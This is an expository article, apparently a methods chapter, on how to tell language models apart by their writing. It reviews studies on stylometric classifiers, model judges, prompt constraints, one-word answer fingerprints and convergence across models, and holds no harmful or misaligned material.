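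Varying the number of training prompts is a useful check. If accuracy is 57% with four training prompts, 63% with eight and 68% with sixteen, it would probably rise further with more. If it levels off early, more data of the same kind probably won't help, though a different classifier might.

In *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, Ramdas and Wasserman (2016) examined whether accuracy is a sensible test statistic in a simple case, where two bell-shaped distributions may have different means. They found that testing a standard classifier's accuracy against chance was "rate-optimal", meaning that the test's sensitivity depends on the size of the problem in the same way as the best possible test's does. It can still need more data than the best test by a constant factor, which matters a lot with only 400 texts.

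Rosenblatt and colleagues are more critical. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review of such tests, reports their finding that with high-dimensional data, accuracy tests never have more power than tests that compare the samples directly. One reason is that setting texts aside for testing leaves fewer for training. Another is that accuracy is a coarse measure, since it counts a correct guess the same whether the classifier gave it a probability of 51% or 99%.

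This criticism applies most clearly when both tests use the same features. If the classifier gets only the embeddings already used for the separation gap, the permutation test on the gap or on MMD is probably the better choice. The classifier adds more when it works from the text itself, because it can then use punctuation and wording that the embeddings barely reflect.

### What classifiers pick up

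Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on much more data. They collected 11,000 texts from each of five chatbots and used 10,000 from each for training. On the remaining texts, the classifier reached the 97.1% accuracy mentioned earlier, while random guessing would score 20%. The chatbots date from 2024 (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example), so the exact figure may not hold for current models.

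The models' habits carried over to new kinds of prompts. To test this, Sun and colleagues used four small open models and four collections of prompts, including real conversations with users and instructions for generating training data. A classifier trained on answers to one collection identified which model wrote answers to another with 88.3% to 99.1% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

Related models were harder to separate. On four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy fell to 59.8%, where chance was again 25%. The hardest pair was the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions, which the classifier told apart 63.1% of the time. Outputs from the same model under different sampling methods were even harder to tell apart, with at most 59.6% accuracy for any two methods. Differences in settings are therefore unlikely to explain the results for different companies' models.

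The same study shows that a small sample can badly understate a difference. With 10 training texts, the classifier scored 40.3% on the four open models, compared with the 96.3% it eventually reached. (The paper gives the chance level as 20%, but with four models it should be 25%.) Accuracy kept improving until about 10,000 training texts, roughly 30 times as many as in the running example.

To find out what the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues altered the five chatbots' texts in several ways and trained a new classifier on each version.

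| Version of the texts | Accuracy (chance level 20%) |
|---|---|
| original | 97.1% |
| words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| letters in random order | 39.1% |
| formatting marks only, with other text masked | 73.1% |
| paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| translation into Chinese | 91.8% |
| one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

Word choice alone seems to be enough to identify most texts, because shuffling the words lowered accuracy by only about eight points. The classifier also did well on paraphrases and translations, which replaced most of the original words. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the models differ in meaning as well as style. They are probably right, but a translation can also preserve layout, length and the order of the points, and accuracy from formatting marks alone was 73.1%. The summaries are better evidence because they remove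 most of these clues, and accuracy on them was still nearly three times chance.

Asking the models to hide these habits lowered accuracy only slightly. On the four open models, it fell from 96.3% to 91.4% when the prompt required plain text, and to 93.0% when the prompt set a limit of 100 words. Both instructions restrict form but leave the content open, so they constrain the answer much less than a request for a one-sentence refusal does.

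### Language models as judges

A tester can also show texts to a language model and ask who wrote them. This needs no training data, but the judge may rely on a stereotype that fits some models and not others.

Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, tested whether models can recognize their own code. Five models wrote solutions to short programming problems and then tried to pick out their own from pairs. GPT-5 chose its own code over Grok 4 Fast's 81.9% of the time. This may not show self-recognition, because GPT-5 writes longer code, and always choosing the longer solution would have scored 97.5%.

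The other models' results followed the same pattern. Across 14 combinations of judge and opponent, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the judge's own solution was longer. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote short code, scored about 30% against every opponent it faced because it kept picking the longer solution as its own. When the judges saw one solution at a time and said whether they had written it, their accuracy, averaged over their own code and others' code, was between 49% and 58%, where chance is 50%.

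Judges could also tell two styles apart but match them to the wrong models. GPT-5.3-Codex had to pick which of two solutions was by Claude Opus 4.6 and which was by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It was right only 7.8% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It tended to credit Claude with solutions that included a docstring, a short description inside the function. That rule would have worked well for Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote a docstring 98% of the time, but Opus 4.6 wrote one in only 7 of 257 solutions. A human judge who doesn't know which style belongs to which model makes the same kind of error.

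An early version of the experiment also leaked the answer, because the prompt named the two authors in the same order as their solutions. The judges scored between 86% and 99% in eight of ten runs. The tester therefore needs to randomise the order of the names separately from the order of the texts.

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed the surface clues by deleting comments, docstrings and type labels, replacing local names with v0, v1 and so on, and standardising the layout. The code still passed the same tests, but ten of twelve repeated results were no longer significantly different from chance. The other two followed differences in length that remained.

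The edited code still carried signs of which model wrote it, though the model judges' results alone would suggest otherwise. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on short runs of characters, keeping all the solutions to a problem in the same group. Given the same choice between two solutions, the classifier was right 58% to 96% of the time on the edited code, depending on the pair of models. On pairs that included GPT-5, it scored at least 93%, while no model judge scored above 58%. A model judge can therefore return a null result even when a fairly basic classifier would find a difference.

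Comparing against simple rules is useful for trained classifiers too. If "choose the longer text" scored 67% on the constraining prompts in the running example, the classifier's 68% would be almost no improvement. A consistent difference in length is still a difference between A and B, but the tester should report it as a difference in length rather than as a distinctive voice.

### Naming the author of a single text

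The strongest current models can sometimes identify a text's author without a list of candidates. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, collected 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models made by 11 companies. Every model worked from the same 25 prompts for each type of text. Five judges then read one text at a time, without web access, and named the model they thought had written it. The table shows how often they named the right company, model family (such as Claude Opus) and exact model.

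| What the judge named correctly | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, all texts | 59.9% | 49.7% | 44.8% | 22.6% | 11.1% |
| Company, texts from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI | 99.8% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 58.8% | 28.7% |
| Company, texts from the other eight | 35.1% | 19.8% | 12.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Family, all texts | 41.0% | 31.6% | 27.9% | 7.9% | 3.1% |
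| Exact model, all texts | 10.7% | 5.8% | 7.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The near-perfect scores for the three largest companies partly reflect how often the judges gave those names. Fable 5.2 recognised 99.3% of Anthropic's texts, but it also credited Anthropic with many texts from other companies, so only 51% of its "Anthropic" answers were correct. For "OpenAI" the figure was 39%. These percentages depend on the mix of texts and would be higher in a collection with fewer texts from smaller companies. Still, someone with an anonymous text needs to know how often the answer "Anthropic" is correct, which the 99.3% doesn't measure.

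The judges were also much worse at identifying new models. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three oldest models, all released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Its training data presumably included little or no writing by the newer models. If A and B are recent, a tester shouldn't expect a model judge to recognise either by name. Labelled examples might help, as they help people, and a classifier trained on A's and B's own texts avoids the problem.

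### When the style comes from another model

The most interesting mistakes were about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fable 5.2 correctly named Moonshot for 93% of texts by the earlier Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by K2.6, but for none of K3's. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed nearly all of K3's texts to Claude.

Desai and colleagues consider two explanations. One is *distillation*, training a model on another model's output, which Anthropic has accused Moonshot of doing with Claude. The other is that judges give a familiar name when they don't recognise a text. A classifier can make the same mistake when the right answer isn't among its options. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the training data and tested their classifier on Grok's texts, it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT.

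When the judges attributed most open models' texts to Claude, they cited few of Claude's typical traits, so they seem to have been falling back on a familiar name. For K3, they cited many more, including dry wit and, in Argon's case, dashes with spaces around them. The judges' stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, since a judge that has settled on "Claude" may look for reasons to support it. But Opus 5.5 and Argon also attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, and cited far fewer of Claude's traits for those. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same shift toward Claude. K3 therefore probably writes more like Claude than its predecessors did, although this doesn't prove that Moonshot trained it on Claude's output.

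Experiments with known training data show that a style can spread through that data. Sun and colleagues trined two different base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%. They also trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma, and a classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy.

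A model can pick up another model's writing style without claiming to be that model. Experimenters had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash imitate one another, then trained three other models on the imitations, using 1,000 answers per run. Over 36 runs, the trained models' writing shifted about 10.6 percentage points towards the imitated model's style, as scored by a classifier. They claimed to be that model only 0.3 points more often, which is indistinguishable from no change.

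After training on model-written answers, models claimed to be the model that had actually written them 17.7 points more often than after training on human answers. This figure needs some caution because training on human answers also made all three models much less likely to give their original names, and most conditions had only one training run. But the main result fits the behaviour of Kimi K2.5, which introduced itself as Claude in the survey of model names, although Fable 5.2 recognised nearly all of its texts as Moonshot's.

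In the running example, the classifier's scores of 68% and 94% show that A and B write differently and that the difference carries over to new prompts of the same kind. They don't show that A's style originated with A, because the classifier would separate A from B just as well if A had learned its style from a third model, C. To find out, the tester would need to have C answer the same 40 prompts and train a classifier to separate A from C.

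## When the prompt leaves little room to differ

A and B were harder to tell apart on the constraining prompts in all three tests. When few outputs would satisfy a prompt, we should expect judges to perform near chance and the gap to be small, whether or not the models differ elsewhere. A null result on such a prompt is therefore very weak evidence that the models are alike in general.

A null result on refund refusals is only weak evidence that two models write alike. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the models write differently on open prompts. If they don't differ, a test on refusals at the 5% significance level will give a null result 95% of the time. If they do differ, but refusals leave little room for the difference to show, the test might still give a null result 85% of the time. A null result should then raise the tester's confidence that the models write alike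 from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. A null result on open prompts, from a test that missed a real difference only 20% of the time, would have raised it to 83%.

A difference that appears even under a restrictive prompt is much more informative. Both models received the same words, so neither the wording alone nor training they have in common can explain why their answers differ. A habit that shows even in a one-sentence refusal is also unlikely to be confined to that kind of text. A clear difference is therefore strong evidence that the models themselves differ, provided the tester has ruled out hidden system prompts and unequal settings. But a result that only just reaches the 5% standard is fairly weak evidence, since in the example above it is only three times as likely if the models differ as if they don't (15% against 5%).

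Even a small change to a prompt can reveal a difference between models. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a fruit." GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Fable 5 both answered "mango" 20 times out of 20, so the plain request alone showed no difference between them. Parikh then requested the word in JSON, a format for passing data between programs. Terra switched to "apple" all 20 times, while Fable still answered "mango" 19 times.

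### Content, form, length and role

Prompts can constrain a model in several ways, and these don't all hide the same things.

A constraint on *content* fixes what the answer must contain. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of how a company can tell whether someone has copied its system prompt. They measured whether a suspected copy's answers resemble the original's more than answers given under an unrelated system prompt do. If a question has one accepted answer, all of these answers look alike, so the comparison finds no difference even if someone copied the prompt.

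Chen and colleagues found that the choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variance in their similarity scores, averaged over seven benchmarks. It explained only 1.7% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but 42.9% on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Word problems also have a single right answer, but they can be solved in different ways, and Chen and colleagues attribute the large effect to different styles of step-by-step reasoning.

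A constraint on *form* fixes the layout, format or tone. It can also narrow the content, as the no-colons rule did in the plastic-bottle study. Parikh isolated this effect by changing only the clause about format in 31 requests to 44 models. He measured *surprisal*, which is how unexpected an answer is given the other models' answers. Asking for JSON lowered the average from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, roughly equivalent to the share of other models giving the same answer rising from 29% to 33%. For the request "Pick a word", the number of distinct answers fell from 52 to 36.

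It is hard to predict which formats will do this. XML had nearly the same effect as JSON, while YAML and CSV had no reliable effect over the whole set. Asking for the answer in square brackets made the models' answers more varied. Parikh tried only one wording of each request, so the wording may account for some of these differences.

Form matters most when outputs contain little else to compare. On a task with very short outputs, Chen and colleagues added one sentence to the copied prompt to request a formal tone. A copy had scored higher than an unrelated prompt 97.8% of the time, but with the added sentence it did so 54.7% of the time, where chance is 50%.

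A length limit reduces the evidence in each text but doesn't necessarily restrict the choice of answer. "Name a poet" has hundreds of good answers, even if only one word is allowed. A prompt that allows a longer answer can leave less choice. The response to "Rewrite this paragraph without changing its meaning" may be a hundred words long, but the prompt determines most of its content.

An assigned role gives every model the same character to play. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which several models were instructed to write as a pirate or a scientist, and each model then read the results. The researchers measured how uncertain each model's next-word predictions were. Every model was less uncertain after its own text than after another model's text in the same role, so the role hadn't erased the differences between them. This doesn't show that a person could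 notice those differences, since the measure uses probabilities that people never see.

### Estimating the room a prompt leaves

To say how constraining a prompt is, the tester needs some measure of how many different answers it allows. Simply counting the distinct answers in a sample gives too much weight to rare ones. The *effective number* of answers corrects for this:

effective number = e^H, where H = −Σ p × ln p

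Here p is the share of the sample that gave each answer. Four equally common answers have an effective number of 4, but the number falls to 1.8 if one answer has 85% of the sample and the other three have 5% each.

The result depends on who answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had another model label what each one compared time to. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85% compared time to a river, and the effective number was 1.86. The prompt "Write a metaphor about time" allows many other comparisons, but the models used few of them. A tester who relied only on their answers would have wrongly attributed the similarity to the prompt.

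The pilot answers should therefore come from people as well as from models outside the study. If people also converge on two or three answers, the prompt is probably limiting the range of answers. If people give many different answers and models give few, the consistency comes from the models.

Asking people to estimate the number of possible answers works less well. Annotators for *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the study whose time metaphors Schaeffer's team re-examined, judged whether a prompt had fewer than 3 reasonable answers, 3 to 10, 10 to 20, or more than 20. They often disagreed, and the study classed a prompt as highly open if even one annotator chose "more than 20". Answers from 42 models had an average similarity of 0.800 on those prompts and 0.837 on the rest. The small difference may mean that models don't vary their answers much more when a prompt allows it, but letting one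 annotator decide could also have put many prompts in the wrong group.

Automatic measures aren't reliable either. Yu, Jabbar and colleagues tested them in *Generation Space Size* (2025) on pairs of prompts built so that one allows more answers than the other. For example, "Write an email" allows everything that "Write an email to Dan" allows, and more. They drew ten answers per prompt from each of five small models and checked whether each measure gave the more open prompt the higher score. The two best measures, both based on the spread of embeddings, were right 59% to 75% of the time depending on the model, while guessing would be right half the time. Some of the errors may come from the models rather than the measures, since a model can give equally narrow answers to both prompts.

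Still, the construction itself is useful, because removing a requirement can never reduce the number of acceptable answers. The tester can lift one constraint at a time and watch what happens to the difference between the models. The refund prompt has a constraint on content (the answer must refuse a refund) and one on length (it must be one sentence). Suppose the tester lifts the corresponding constraints on all 20 constraining prompts and gets these invented results:

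| Version of the prompts | Effective number of answers | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| both constraints | 2.5 | 68% |
| any length, fixed content | 3 | 70% |
| one sentence, free content | 9 | 80% |
| any length, free content | 25 | 92% |

Lifting the length limit gains only 2 percentage points when the content is fixed, but 12 when the content is free. A tester who had lifted the limit only with the content fixed would have concluded that length hardly matters. Similarly, according to *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025), image diversity drops quickly as a prompt gets longer and then levels off, probably because later details overlap with earlier ones. If text behaves the same way, removing one of several overlapping constraints may change very little, so the tester should also try removing them together.

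### Eight models on open and constrained tasks

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) provide the best direct evidence on how constraining a prompt affects how recognisable a model's writing is, in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They took one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, and collected each model's answers to 799 prompts. They then used a classifier to identify which of the eight models wrote each text, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. They kept all the answers to a prompt on the same side of the train/test split.

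They trained separate classifiers on different features and altered the texts to see which clues remained. One alteration removed up to 15 words from each end, then all formatting, capital letters and punctuation. In another, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased the whole text. The table shows the accuracy for each version. "All features" combines layout, grammar, wording and ordinary embeddings. "Centred embeddings" are embeddings after prompt-centring across all eight models.

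| Version of the texts | Layout and length | Wording | Embeddings | All features | Centred embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 52.4% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| surface clues removed | 25.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% | 69.4% |
| paraphrased | 48.1% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% | 75.2% |
| paraphrased, then surface clues removed | 23.1% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% | 59.4% |

Even after the harshest treatment, the combined features identified the right model more than half the time. The paraphraser was told to keep the facts, tone, approximate length and broad order, so the remaining clues probably include the content of each model's answers. Shorter extracts contained fewer of these clues. For longer answers given the same treatment, accuracy was about 22% with the first 50 words and about 27% with the last 50, compared with about 50% for the full text.

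Nearly all of these prompts were open, but one set of 200 covered five tasks with 40 prompts each, and two of those tasks were much more constrained. *Rewriting* meant rewording a supplied passage without changing its central meaning, and *source synthesis* meant combining four supplied notes into one response. Modarres and colleagues trained on the other three sets and tested on this one.

| Task | Best ordinary features | Embeddings | Centred embeddings |
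|---|---|---|---|
| explanation | 87.5% | 55.0% | 86.6% |
| argument or advice | 96.3% | 72.2% | 93.8% |
| creative writing | 90.6% | 68.8% | 92.2% |
| rewriting | 35.9% | 30.3% | 48.8% |
| source synthesis | 39.4% | 26.3% | 53.1% |

Accuracy fell by more than half on the two constrained tasks, even though the models and the trained classifiers stayed the same. With all the features combined, the classifier recognised 82.5% of GPT-4.1's texts on argument and advice but only 12.5% of its rewrites, which is the chance level. Anyone who had tested GPT-4.1 only on rewriting would have found nothing distinctive about it.

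By contrast, the classifier recognised 75% of Claude Haiku 4.5's rewrites and all 40 of its syntheses, which makes the model something like the strong person in Schmitt and colleagues' theory. It recognised 55% of Llama 4 Maverick's rewrites and 90% of its syntheses. The other six models averaged only 21% on source synthesis, so the overall 39.4% describes hardly any of the models well. The two models' high rates could also mean that the classifier defaulted to their names in unclear cases. Checking that would require knowing how often its "Claude" answers were wrong.

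The low scores may also understate what a classifier could detect. This one was trained mostly on open prompts, and one trained on rewrites might find clues that are useful only for rewrites. But unfamiliar prompts can't be the main reason for the drop, because accuracy stayed high on the explanation, advice and creative prompts, which came from the same unfamiliar set.

Prompt-centring raised the accuracy of embeddings across all 200 prompts from 50.50% to 74.88%. Modarres and colleagues argue that it helps most on the constrained tasks, which is true when centred embeddings are compared with the best ordinary features. Centred embeddings beat those features by 12.8 points on rewriting and 13.8 on source synthesis, while the two were within 3 points of each other on the open tasks. Compared with plain embeddings, however, centring added the most points on explanation (31.6) and the fewest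 on rewriting (18.4).

Centring roughly tripled the margin above chance (12.5%) on source synthesis and doubled it on rewriting, but multiplied it by only 1.4 to 1.7 on the other tasks. This makes sense if a constrained prompt determines most of an answer's embedding, because centring removes the part shared by all answers to that prompt.

Centring requires an answer from every candidate model to the same prompt. The tester in the running example has these answers because the design is crossed. Someone with only a single anonymous email has to rely on the ordinary features, which are weaker.

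Modarres and colleagues also point out that the traces may partly come from the software that serves a model rather than the model itself. To check that training alone can leave traces, they gave two open models a little extra training in mathematics and kept everything else the same. Classifiers based on wording then told the altered versions from the originals with about 60% accuracy for one model and 70% for the other, where chance was 50%.

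### Identifying a model from one-word answers

In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) identified models from one-word answers, which seem to leave even less room to differ than a rewrite. This worked because his questions limited only the length of the answer. He asked 94 models 96 questions, such as "Name a smell" and "Name a villain", eight times each. Models often give the same popular answer, but many also repeatedly give unusual ones.

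His method counts how often each model gives each answer to each question. To identify an unknown model, it adds up the log probabilities of the observed answers under each candidate, then picks the candidate with the highest total. It adds a small constant to every count so that one answer a model has never given before doesn't rule that model out.

Given one answer to each of 5 questions, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 28.1% of cases. Its accuracy rose to 78.2% with 20 questions and 92.5% with 40. Guessing would be right 1.1% of the time. A simpler method that checked only each model's most common answers was about 76% accurate with 40 questions, so the less common answers also help identify the model.

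Parikh also ran a blinded test. He queried ten of the models through a different provider, DeepInfra, under random code names, and recorded the method's guesses before looking at the key. With nearly all the questions asked twice each, the method got all ten right, though with so few models the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from 69% to 100%. With only the 20 best questions, it got eight right. The two sets of answers may not have been completely independent, because the reference answers came through OpenRouter, which passes requests to DeepInfra among other companies.

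Adding a system prompt made identification harder. Parikh gave 14 of the models either a generic instruction or a made-up persona, and compared their answers with profiles collected without a system prompt.

| Questions and answers | No system prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 questions, two answers each | 66% | 60% | 56% |
| 20 questions, two answers each | 90% | 82% | 74% |
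| 31 questions, two answers each | 98% | 89% | 86% |
| 31 questions, four answers each | 100% | 94% | 91% |

The generic prompt caused a drop of 6 to 9 percentage points, and the persona caused a drop of 9 to 16. Using more answers made up for most of the loss. "Ava" is a very mild role, though, and a detailed character with its own tastes in food and poetry might change far more of the answers.

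The method always picks one of the models it has profiles for, so it would match an unknown model to the closest profile. Settings can also cause a wrong match. The method identified one provider's version of Kimi K2.5 as the older Kimi K2. The other providers' versions had been reasoning before they answered, and when Parikh turned their reasoning off, the method identified all three that still gave one-word answers as Kimi K2 too. So the mismatch probably comes from a setting rather than a different model, although we can't tell which from the answers alone.

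These results are compatible with the low scores on rewriting. Parikh's method used many separate choices, while attribution in the rewriting test relied on a single text whose content was mostly fixed.

### How weak clues add up

The word "unfortunately" in the refund refusals shows how quickly weak evidence accumulates. In the earlier example, A used it in 60% of refusals and B in 24%. If we start with even odds, a refusal that contains the word favours A by 0.60 / 0.24 = 2.5 to 1. A refusal without it favours B, because it multiplies the odds for A by 0.40 / 0.76 ≈ 0.53. Neither is worth much alone. But suppose someone receives ten refusals from the same unknown model, and six contain the word, as we would expect from A. The odds in favour of A are then

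2.5⁶ × 0.526⁴ ≈ 19 to 1

With twenty refusals in the same proportions, they are about 350 to 1.

Taking a majority vote over several texts by the same model is a cruder way to combine the evidence. If the errors are independent, accuracy improves as follows:

| Accuracy on one text | 5 texts | 25 texts | 101 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| 68% | 81% | 97% | over 99.9% |

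The classifier's 68% accuracy on constraining prompts would therefore rise to 97% with a majority vote over 25 texts. Chen and colleagues make the same argument about copied system prompts. Their method detects a copy on 78.6% of individual queries, and they show that a majority vote over 25 independent queries would detect it more than 98% of the time.

Errors are rarely independent, though. If A phrases one refund refusal the way B usually does, collecting a hundred copies of it will only make the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. The formula for repeated judges gives a rough estimate of the effect. With a correlation of 0.05 between texts from the same prompt, 101 texts from one prompt are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and adding more texts could never raise that above 20. At 60% accuracy per text, the majority vote would then be right about 80% of the time instead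 of 98%. A hundred texts spread evenly over 20 prompts would be equivalent to about 83 independent ones, and accuracy would be roughly 97%.

Parikh found a much smaller advantage from extra questions. Asking forty questions once gave 92.5% accuracy, and asking twenty questions twice gave 90.7%. His method keeps a separate record for each question, so a pattern that appears on only one question still helps to identify the model. The running example's classifier has to apply a general rule to prompts it hasn't seen, so it can benefit more from varied questions.

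Parikh's check of commercial providers shows how small the individual clues can be. Of 96 versions of open models, 92 matched the model the provider claimed to offer. In the weakest match, the claimed model led the runner-up by only 0.12 per question on the natural-log scale, so it made the answers to a typical question about 13% more likely. Over 96 questions, that adds up to 11.5, or odds of about 100,000 to 1. The real odds must be lower, because many of the questions carry similar information. When Parikh picked the ten most useful questions from each half of the data, the two lists shared only four.

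The tester can use the same principle with human judges by having each judge compare ten refusals from model A with model B's refusals of the same ten prompts. The judge would then see "unfortunately" about six times in one set and two or three times in the other, a difference she couldn't detect from a single pair.

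## When different models agree because they were trained alike

Models also agree on open prompts. Suppose models A and B each answer "Write 200 words on anything you like" ten times, and each writes about a lighthouse keeper six times. The prompt allows almost any subject, so it can't fully explain the agreement. Two models might choose the same subject by coincidence, but if ten models from other companies also often choose it, the cause is probably in their training.

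Models from different companies have a lot of training in common. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), which compares chatbots' legal judgments with people's, lists similar architectures, the same task of predicting the next token, and overlapping methods of fine-tuning (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Companies also draw on much of the same public text, and some train on other models' output. Sun and colleagues showed that shared data can make models alike when they trained Llama and Gemma on ChatGPT dialogues and the two became hard to tell apart. It is harder to show that shared data explains a particular case of agreement, because outsiders rarely know what text a company used.

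### Agreement on open prompts

The best-known evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind*. It took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and had 25 models answer each one 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a prompt had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Between answers from different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

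Some answers shared whole phrases. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though both come from one company. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river, and a smaller cluster of answers compared it to a weaver. The study suggests shared data pipelines and contamination from AI-written text as possible causes, but does not establish the cause.

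A similarity of 0.8 is meaningful only in comparison with another figure. The study compared it with random pairs of answers from the whole collection, which all scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that almost any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score higher than that, whether people or models wrote them, because they share a topic. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* itself says that the random pairs are not "a matched baseline".

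Schaeffer's team therefore used pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, whose median similarity was about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team sorted the ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the stricter comparison weakens the original finding but doesn't eliminate it.

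However, the 61.2% describes pairs of answers by the same model, so it is better evidence that each model repeats itself than that different models agree. The lowest average for different models is 0.71, roughly the same as for pairs with different ideas. The stricter baseline isn't perfect either, since it also comes from models' answers and may include a style they all share.

Qiu and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing distances between models with distances within each model, because a shared prompt affects both equally. But a habit that all the models share also affects both, so the comparison can't detect it.

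Reading the answers is more informative than comparing their embeddings. Schaeffer's team labelled 2,150 of the original time metaphors, from 43 models, in the same way as their own. A river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving, the supposed second cluster, in only 3.3%. This makes the agreement between models look stronger, because nine answers in ten used the same image.

That still doesn't show whether the models or the prompt made the river so common. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, and people might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer's team ran a small survey to find out, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submitted answers and didn't use them.

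They also tested different wordings of the prompt. Across 12 topics, the most common idea originally made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. With the most effective rewordings, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, the share fell to about 35%. The 35% figure is uncertain because the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. The most common idea may come from training, but the prompt still affects how often models give it.

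### One-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured agreement without embeddings. He put 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than 20 labs, eight times each, and counted identical one-word answers. He used the same kind of question to tell models apart in *Forty Questions*, but here he looked at what they had in common.

Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools, and rose 92% of the flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total, and the median share of the top answer was 58%. When the request was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Even models that avoided the most common answer tended to agree on the alternative. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

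The one-word limit doesn't explain most of this. When Parikh removed it and took the first answer that each reply settled on, oak still made up 95% of the tree answers and rose 85% of the flower answers. Names were an exception. The most common painter was Picasso with the limit and Vincent van Gogh without it.

Word frequency alone doesn't explain the agreement either. Parikh calculated that if models had chosen among the observed answers in proportion to each word's frequency in ordinary text, the top answer's share would have averaged 12%. It actually averaged 63%. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables were "potato".

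The comparison with people is the most useful for separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of training. For 20 of the categories, Parikh had *category-production norms*, which record what people say when asked to name members of a category. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20. Models also tended to leave out people's second most common answers, such as orange and tomato.

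People and models asked to name a fruit face the same choice, so something else must make the models' answers more concentrated than people's. People in such studies usually list several items, though, so the tasks may not match exactly. Models may also have learned the typical answer from human writing and give it more often than people do. Their agreement would still come from shared training, because they learned that answer from similar text.

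### Stories from similar prompts

A third approach compares answers to the same prompt with answers to a *matched prompt*, which is different but similar. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, did this with 51,240 stories from an existing collection. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had each written one story for each of 10,248 prompts. The collection records each story's narrative features, such as who tells it, whether it has a single climax, and whether events appear in order, and Payam used 213 of them.

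For each pair of models, he first measured how far apart their stories for the same prompt were. He then compared the first model's story with the second model's stories for the three most similar other prompts. If D_same and D_matched are the average distances, his index is

index = (D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

An index of 0 would mean that two models' stories are no more alike when they share a prompt than when their prompts are matched. The index averaged 0.409 over seven groups of features, so stories from the same prompt were about 41% closer than stories from matched prompts.

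Payam wanted to know how much of this came from features the prompt had fixed. If a prompt asks for a story told by a widow, two first-person stories don't show a shared habit. He had a program remove the features most closely related to each prompt, and the index barely changed, ending at 0.406. But the program removed only about 2 of the 213 features per prompt, and it agreed with Payam's judgment on only 62% of cases near its cutoff. The small change is therefore weak evidence that the prompt had little influence.

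Closer matches made more difference. The table shows the index when Payam compared each prompt only with its nearest neighbour and discarded prompts whose neighbour wasn't similar enough.

| Minimum similarity of the two prompts | Prompts left | Index |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10,248 | 0.397 |
| 0.65 | 6,048 | 0.389 |
| 0.70 | 2,223 | 0.352 |
| 0.75 | 690 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 383 | 0.174 |

The remaining prompts differ from the full set, which may account for some of the fall. Some of it also comes from how the index is calculated. If the matched prompt were identical to the original, both distances would compare stories for the same prompt, and the index would be about zero however alike the models were. A closer match therefore isn't necessarily a better control, because it also removes some of the effect the tester wants to measure.

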